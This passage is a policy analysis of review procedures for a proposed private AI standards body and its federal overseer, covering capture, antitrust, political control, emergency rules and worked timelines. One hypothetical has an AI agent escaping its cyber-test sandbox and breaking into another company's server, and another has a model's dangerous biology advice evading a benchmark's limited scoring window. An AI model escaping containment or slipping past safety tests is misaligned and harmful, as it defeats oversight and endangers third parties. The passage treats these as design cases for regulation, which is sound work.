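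Layered review would help with capture only if someone other than the industry decided which rules need prior approval. Under Thomas's April plan, a captured standards body could call a weaker test a benchmark update and use it until the agency noticed. His July plan prevents this if every update counts as a new rule.

### Keeping competitors out

Large developers might also use strict rules to exclude smaller ones. Thomas thinks this danger is less serious for AI developers than for small brokerage firms, because a company that can spend billions of dollars training a model can afford to comply. Potential competitors and their investors could also object during public comment.

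The answer is fairly persuasive for compliance costs, but a rule can exclude a competitor in other ways. If every developer had to be able to withdraw a released model, a company with an online service could comply easily, but a developer that publishes its weights could not comply at all. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that SAFA could shut open-source developers out of writing the standards. Thomas's plan has a similar gap, since companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the agency's rules without taking part in the private body.

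An overseer can anticipate such a rule more easily when the standards body has few members. Thomas argues that an agency could supervise a dozen labs much more closely than the SEC can supervise thousands of brokers. But a dozen large companies may also find it easier to agree among themselves.

### Antitrust exposure

Competitors who agree on safety rules risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. He notes that FINRA's members can agree on standards of conduct because their organization has a basis in statute. Without a similar law, SAFA's members would be subject to the ordinary antitrust rules.

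The risk depends on what the body does. Accrediting auditors or agreeing on an incident-reporting form seems fairly safe. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would be much harder to defend, because rivals would be jointly holding back products. Prior approval would be useful for a slowdown even in a regime that otherwise relied on later annulment, because the agency could check that the proposal had a genuine safety purpose and an end date before any company delayed a release.

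A broad exception could let companies use a safety agreement to protect their market shares. Congress could limit the exception to rules that the agency had approved after public comment. Ordinary rules that took effect at once would then lack protection until the agency confirmed them, so members would have a reason to submit doubtful ones voluntarily.

Thomas also suggests a way to start before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organize industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust liability. SAFA would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. SAFA would then have an overseer without a new statute, though a later president could withdraw support.

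FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the three vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force. His agency enforces competition law, so its view of industry agreements could affect the task force's recommendations and the labs' willingness to sign such agreements before Congress creates an exception.

### A regulator under the White House

Some critics fear political interference through the supervising agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator that the White House controls. TechCentral reports a similar complaint about Hassabis's plan, that Washington might keep its power to switch off models and only find it easier to use. According to thezvi, Ball had a related worry about the June executive order, that classified testing could turn into a licensing system, and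 he preferred mostly unclassified tests by CAISI.

Thomas accepts that the president can now control any supervising agency. He would therefore rely on the private body's board to keep the system independent. Directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

This would protect the directors' jobs more than their decisions. Under Thomas's July plan, the agency would also approve the budget, veto new directors, hear appeals, punish the body for failing to enforce its rules, and write rules when the body's proposals were inadequate. An administration that wanted weaker tests could pressure the board without dismissing anyone, for example by delaying the budget for six months while asking for a proposal to shorten the tests.

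Removing the agency's powers would make capture worse. As reported, SAFA would be largely free of White House control, but the three companies that created it could loosen its standards without having to persuade anyone else. The Cato Institute describes the same problem in constitutional terms, arguing that private companies are left with public power if supervision is weak, but that strong supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

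Treating weaker and stricter safeguards differently would reduce this conflict. The agency could veto changes that weaken safeguards. Changes that strengthen them would need only a quick provisional order from the agency to become binding, and the agency could annul them later. A president could then block a relaxation without being able to order one. But the agency could still refuse the provisional order, and Thomas's plan would also let it write its own rules. To keep the protection, Congress would have to limit that rule-writing power to adding safeguards or strengthening existing ones.

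Foreign governments would also notice who controlled the body. Google and Thomas both want countries to recognize one another's model approvals. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. If the White House could quietly lower those standards, a foreign regulator would have good reason to repeat the tests itself.

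## Drafting the review clauses for an AI standards body

The hypothetical regime below, whose numbers are invented, shows how a drafter could write the review clauses that most of the American proposals leave out. Suppose Congress creates a private standards body that about a dozen frontier developers must join, and a federal agency with five commissioners to oversee it. Congress also appoints a public advocate who can challenge the agency's decisions in court.

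The regime uses prior approval, immediate effect, and the provisional orders suggested earlier. Under a provisional order, the overseer puts a stricter rule into force within two business days and reviews it fully afterward.

### Sorting eight rules

| Rule | Needs prior approval | Can move faster |
|---|---|---|
| Membership threshold | Every change | Nothing |
| Board composition | Every change | Nothing |
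| Risk thresholds | Raising one | Lowering one, by provisional order |
| Required tests | Dropping or shortening one | Adding or lengthening one, by provisional order |
| Benchmark versions | A less strict version | An equally strict or stricter version, at once |
| Incident-report forms | Dropping a type of incident | Adding a type, by provisional order; new wording, at once |
| Fees | A new way of dividing them among members | A new rate within limits set by Congress, at once |
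| Auditor qualifications | Lowering one | Raising one, by provisional order |

Changes to the first two rules need approval in either direction because it is hard to tell which direction is safer. A lower membership threshold covers more companies, but existing members could also use it to burden a rival. Thomas would let the overseer add individual companies that had plainly arranged their business to stay outside the rules.

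Thomas also suggests that Congress set upper and lower limits on the industry charge, as a percentage of spending on computing power. Fee changes within those limits can take effect at once, but they still need later review. The SEC (2021) suspended fee changes for cToM, a market data product, after they had taken effect on filing. A flat fee that Google would hardly notice could keep a startup out of the market.

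Corrections of typing errors need even less review. The CFTC's rule, in eCFR's *Self-certification of rules*, lets futures exchanges make such corrections without certifying them if they send the agency a weekly summary. The AI standards body could do the same.

### Tracks, deadlines and silence

> The standards body files the text, marked up against the last version the overseer approved, with the track it proposes and its reasons. The overseer may move the change to prior approval within ten business days. Neither body may move a change out of prior approval.

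> Under prior approval, the overseer decides within 60 days of publishing the change. It may take 30 more days if it publishes its reasons. If it does not decide, the change fails, and the standards body or the public advocate may ask a court to order a decision.

> A provisional order lapses after 90 days unless the overseer approves the rule. The overseer must decide by day 75.

The 15 days between the decision deadline and the lapse give the public advocate time to go to court if the overseer tries to block a stricter rule by ignoring it.

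The standards body could file a mild text and replace it on day 55, leaving the overseer only five days of its 60-day limit to review the replacement. The CFTC prevents this by restarting its review when an exchange amends a filing, unless the agency asked for the amendment or the amendment is not substantive. The AI regime should copy that rule.

> If a change took effect immediately, the overseer may suspend it at any time in its first year, or later if new evidence of danger appears. One commissioner may suspend it for ten days, and a majority may continue the suspension. The earlier text then applies again, and the standards body must refile the change for prior approval.

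The CFTC lets its staff stay a new rule before it takes effect, but only the commissioners can stay one that is already in force. That protects exchanges from a hasty official. For AI, waiting for a full meeting could be more dangerous, so these clauses let a single commissioner stay a rule already in force for a few days.

The refiling requirement has a precedent in the U.S. Code. For certain rules about security futures, which are futures on individual shares or narrow groups of them, the SEC can cancel a change within 60 days and make the exchange file it again. This seems safer for AI than an ordinary SEC suspension, because a suspended rule can take effect again if the SEC misses a deadline.

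### Grounds, reasons and confidential evidence

> The overseer must refuse a change that loosens a safeguard unless the standards body shows that the change will not materially increase the risk of mass casualties or serious damage to essential services. The overseer may refuse a change that tightens a safeguard only if it finds that the change would make people less safe, or would shut out competitors without a real safety benefit. It must refuse any change that the standards body had no power to make or adopted by the wrong procedure.

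This clause describes the harm instead of listing today's dangers, so the overseer could also act on new ones. "Materially" is vague, and the first few decisions would have to define it. After a refusal, the standards body could file a revised version, but it could not send substantially the same text through as ordinary. Under a similar CFTC rule, the agency's objection counts as evidence that the exchange cannot truthfully certify the same text again.

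> Each filing describes any serious objection from directors, members or their safety staff that the final text did not resolve, or states that there was none. The overseer publishes its vote, its reasons and any dissent.

Futures exchanges already have to report opposing views this way, but an exchange writes the summary itself and may make a strong objection sound weak. Thomas proposes a standing committee of safety officers from the member companies, and its members could attach objections in their own words.

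*Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which governs how member states check the European Commission's implementing acts, goes further on publicity by requiring the Commission to keep a register of drafts, agendas and voting results and to publish an annual report. Outsiders could use a similar register to measure most of the failures discussed below.

> The overseer sees all the evidence. The standards body may black out parts of the public copy that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. If the overseer rejects a redaction, the standards body must publish that part. Two outside scientists with security clearance read the full file and publish their view on whether the evidence supports the decision.

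Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the clearance needed for sensitive cyber or biological tests. The two scientists would therefore be American, and a foreign government might not trust their word.

### Emergency rules and when they expire

A drafter can copy from existing emergency powers. The table draws on two British laws, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* and the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984*, as well as the EU regulation and the CFTC's certification rule. It also uses a registry agreement between ICANN and Verisign (ICANN, 2026) and Justia's *2018 New York Laws*.

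| Type of rule | How long it lasts | What can end or extend it |
|---|---|---|
| British emergency regulations | Up to 30 days | The government can make new ones |
| Urgent public-health regulations in England | 28 days, unless both Houses of Parliament approve them | A vote against them in either House ends them that day |
| Urgent EU implementing acts | Usually up to six months | Under the stricter of two procedures, a negative committee opinion ends them |
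| ICANN temporary policies | Up to 90 days at a time | The board can reaffirm them for up to a year in total |
| New York emergency measures | Up to 90 days | The agency can readopt them for up to 60 days at a time |
| Futures exchanges' emergency rules | No expiry date in the certification rule | The CFTC can stay them |

The English public-health rule is the closest model for AI because ministers' regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them. But the law lets ministers make new regulations after the old ones lapse, so a government could keep reissuing the same ones.

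ICANN's one-year limit looks stricter. The board must also pass a temporary policy by a two-thirds vote, make it as narrow as feasible and start work on a permanent one immediately. In May 2018 the board adopted a temporary policy on data about domain-name owners to comply with the EU's new privacy law. In February 2019, ICANN (2019) told the companies concerned that the board had reaffirmed the policy for a third time.

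The rule was due to expire on May 20, 2019. Five days earlier, the board approved recommendations that led to ICANN's *Interim Registration Data Policy for gTLDs* (2019), which required companies to keep following the rule's measures. The drafting team wanted a permanent policy in force by February 29, 2020, but ICANN did not publish it until February 2024. Companies had to follow the temporary measures until August 2024 and could choose to keep following them for another year.

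ICANN's community had recommended the interim policy through its normal process, so the policy was not simply a way around the limit. But the industry still operated under an emergency text for more than six years. An expiry clause should therefore cover a rule's content and any replacement with the same effect, and any interim rule should have its own end date.

A drafter also has to decide who can declare an emergency. The federal definition for futures exchanges, reproduced on CustomsMobile, relies on the opinion of the exchange's own governing board. New York is stricter, and its courts have struck down emergency rules because the agency had not properly justified the urgency, according to McDermott's *NY State Administrative Procedures Act & Emergency Authority*. One court held that a potential concern about disruption was not enough.

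> If a specific event shows that serious harm could occur before the normal procedure ends, the standards body may adopt a stricter rule without consultation. It must describe the event and the danger. One commissioner may put the rule into force the same day. The standards body must propose a permanent version within 14 days. The emergency rule lapses after 90 days unless the overseer approves it or a majority of commissioners extends it once for up to 60 days. The standards body may not adopt a rule with the same effect again without a new event.

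> No emergency rule may loosen a safeguard or change the emergency procedure.

The last sentence prevents the standards body from using one emergency to give itself more power in the next. The CFTC similarly requires exchanges to use the normal procedure for rules that set standards for responding to emergencies.

The overseer should also be able to correct an emergency rule without ending it. The CFTC has this power over systemically important derivatives clearing houses. According to the eCFR, they must report an emergency change within 24 hours of making it, and the agency can require them to modify or rescind it.

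### Breaking a deadlock

Under the EU regulation, a deadlock can end in favor of the body that wrote the rule. If a committee of member states reaches no opinion under the stricter procedure, the Commission can normally adopt its draft. If the draft concerns human health or safety, the Commission cannot adopt it at that stage but can take it to an appeal committee. If that committee also reaches no opinion, the Commission may usually adopt the draft. For an AI rule that weakens a safeguard, this procedure would give the standards body an incentive to divide its overseer.

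> A tie or a missing quorum counts as no decision. If the commissioners tie on a stricter rule already in force under a provisional order, the rule continues for up to 60 more days. No rule may be extended more than once.

> If the overseer orders a rule and then rejects two versions of it, or the standards body misses the deadline, the overseer may write the rule itself after public comment. It may do so only to add or strengthen a safeguard.

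The second clause stops the standards body from sending back the same weak text forever. But a president who controls the commissioners can still make sure that they never order a rule.

### Raising a biological-risk threshold

In the earlier example, a score of 70 on a biology benchmark triggers extra safety tests. The standards body wants to raise the threshold to 80.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
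| 0 | The standards body files the change for prior approval. Safety staff at two companies attach objections |
| 2 | The overseer publishes the proposal |
| 32 | Public comments close |
| 40 | The overseer asks for results on models that scored between 70 and 79 |
| 50 | The standards body sends results for six models. The one that scored 76 gave serious help with a weapon |
| 55 | The standards body lowers its proposal to 75, which restarts the 60 days |
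| 56 | The overseer publishes the new version |
| 112 | The overseer refuses the change |

Very little evidence supports the amended proposal. Only three of the six models scored below 75, and the extra tests found nothing dangerous in any of them. If a third of all models scoring below 75 were dangerous, a random sample of three would still have a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of containing only harmless ones.

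To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such models are dangerous, the standards body would need 59 harmless results in a row. There may never be that many frontier models in this narrow range, and similar models from the same few companies are not a random sample. To keep the burden of proof from making the threshold permanent, the overseer should use its refusal to ask for better evidence on each model, such as trials in which biologists try to get dangerous help from it.

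The refusal also burdens developers, who after the 112 days must still run the extra tests on models that may well be harmless.

### Replacing a saturated benchmark

Here, the standards body replaces a saturated benchmark, on which most models score near the top, with a harder version.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The standards body files the new version. Ten existing models get the same result on both versions, so the change takes effect at once |
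| 8 | The overseer leaves it on the immediate track |
| 20 | A developer releases an online model that scores just below the new cutoff and skips the extra tests |
| 47 | An outside evaluator finds that the model gives dangerous laboratory advice |
| 48 | One commissioner suspends the new version, and the old one applies again |
| 55 | The full commission continues the suspension |
| 62 | The model fails the extra tests, and the developer restricts its answers on biology |
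| 90 | The standards body refiles a corrected version for prior approval |
| 140 | The overseer approves it |

The new benchmark covered only the first 500 words of each answer, and this model put the dangerous details later. None of the ten models in the comparison wrote answers that long. Prior approval might not have caught the mistake either, because the overseer would have seen the same ten results.

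The public could use the model for 42 days before the developer restricted it. The overseer could demand the extra tests after release only because the rule covered making a model available as well as releasing it. The overseer did not need the one-year window, but if the evaluator had reported on day 61, an overseer with the SEC's powers could no longer have suspended the change.

For downloadable models, the regime should delay new benchmark versions by 60 days, because a suspension cannot recover weights that have already been published. A developer publishing this model's weights on day 20 would then have had to use the old benchmark, so the model would have gone through the extra tests.

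### Adopting a containment rule after an incident

The day before this timeline starts, a developer is testing how well an AI agent can carry out cyberattacks. The agent escapes the test environment through an internet connection and breaks into another company's server.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The standards body bans live internet connections in such tests, and one commissioner signs the order |
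| 14 | The standards body proposes a permanent rule and opens a consultation |
| 26 | A developer reports that the ban has cut off an alarm that alerts its outside security firm |
| 28 | The overseer modifies the rule to allow one-way alerts |
| 60 | The standards body files the final text with that exception |
| 74 | The overseer approves it |
| 90 | The emergency rule would have lapsed |

The alarm shows why even a stricter rule needs quick review. For 28 days, the ban made one developer's tests less safe in one respect. A normal consultation might have revealed the problem in advance, but developers would have kept running tests with live connections in the meantime.

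Suppose instead that one seat on the commission is vacant and the commissioners split two to two on day 74. The rule continues until day 150. If nobody breaks the tie by then, developers can reconnect their tests on day 151, even if the danger is just as great. The standards body would then need a new incident before it could use the emergency power again. It could still file the ban as an ordinary stricter rule, but the same commissioners would have to agree to a provisional order. This is the main drawback of an expiry date and the reason to allow an extension after a tie.

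### Signs that the regime is failing

The triggers in this table are starting points that a regime would need to adjust to its own number of filings.

| Sign | Trigger | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rising share of changes filed as ordinary | Up 20 percentage points in a year | Recheck a random fifth of them, and move misfiled types to prior approval |
| No refusals and no amendments | None in 30 approval filings | Have outside experts review five of the approved changes again |
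| Approvals slower than model releases | The typical approval takes longer than the typical gap between new frontier models | Hire reviewers, or approve a method once instead of each test |
| Annulments that come after release | Developers had already released models under a quarter of the annulled rules | Move that type of rule to prior approval, or delay its start |
| Repeated emergency renewals | Two extensions on one subject in two years | Require approval from outside the agency for any further extension |
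| Staff who cannot read the evidence | Reviewers miss half of the errors in a test | Borrow specialists, and approve no loosening in that field until reviewers do better |

A large share of ordinary filings is not in itself a bad sign. The CFTC notes that exchanges typically certify their own rules rather than ask for approval. The share can also rise because the overseer widens the category, as the SEC did in 1994 when it let certain non-controversial changes and minor systems changes take effect on filing (SEC, 2008). Small changes may mean nothing. With 50 filings a year, a rise from 60% to 65% is only two or three more ordinary filings, while a rise from 60% to 80% is ten more.

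A year without refusals proves little if the overseer received few filings. Suppose one in ten approval filings deserves to be refused or amended. A careful overseer that receives ten filings has about a 35% chance of seeing no bad ones. With 30 filings, the chance falls to about 4%, so a record without refusals starts to look suspicious.

Speeding up approvals can make other measures worse. An overseer that meets its deadlines by reading less will approve faster, but it will also refuse fewer rules and annul more of them after release. Overseers should therefore publish all six measures together.

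To curb repeated emergency rules, the New York State Senate's *S. 1503*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would require both houses of the legislature to approve a readoption and would cut its length from 60 days to 30. This would take the decision away from the agency, which finds renewal convenient. But a legislature may not be sitting when a rule is about to expire, so the English public-health law does not count days when Parliament is dissolved, between sessions or on a break of more than four days.

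The last sign is the hardest to see from outside, because a reviewer who does not understand the evidence can still write a confident decision. To test its staff, the overseer could have specialists add a serious error to each of 20 old filings and then give the staff those filings to review. The share of errors the staff catch is also an estimate of *q* in the formula for sorting rules. If they catch eight, the best estimate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, so the overseer should repeat the test every year.

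Thomas suggests building the overseer around CAISI, which already has the core expertise. He would separate its model-testing staff from NIST and leave standards writing at NIST, so that the rule reviewers would not be colleagues of the people who write government standards on the same subjects. The reviewers would still need practice in reading rules, because an expert who can find a dangerous ability in a model may not notice that a new definition lets a developer skip the test.
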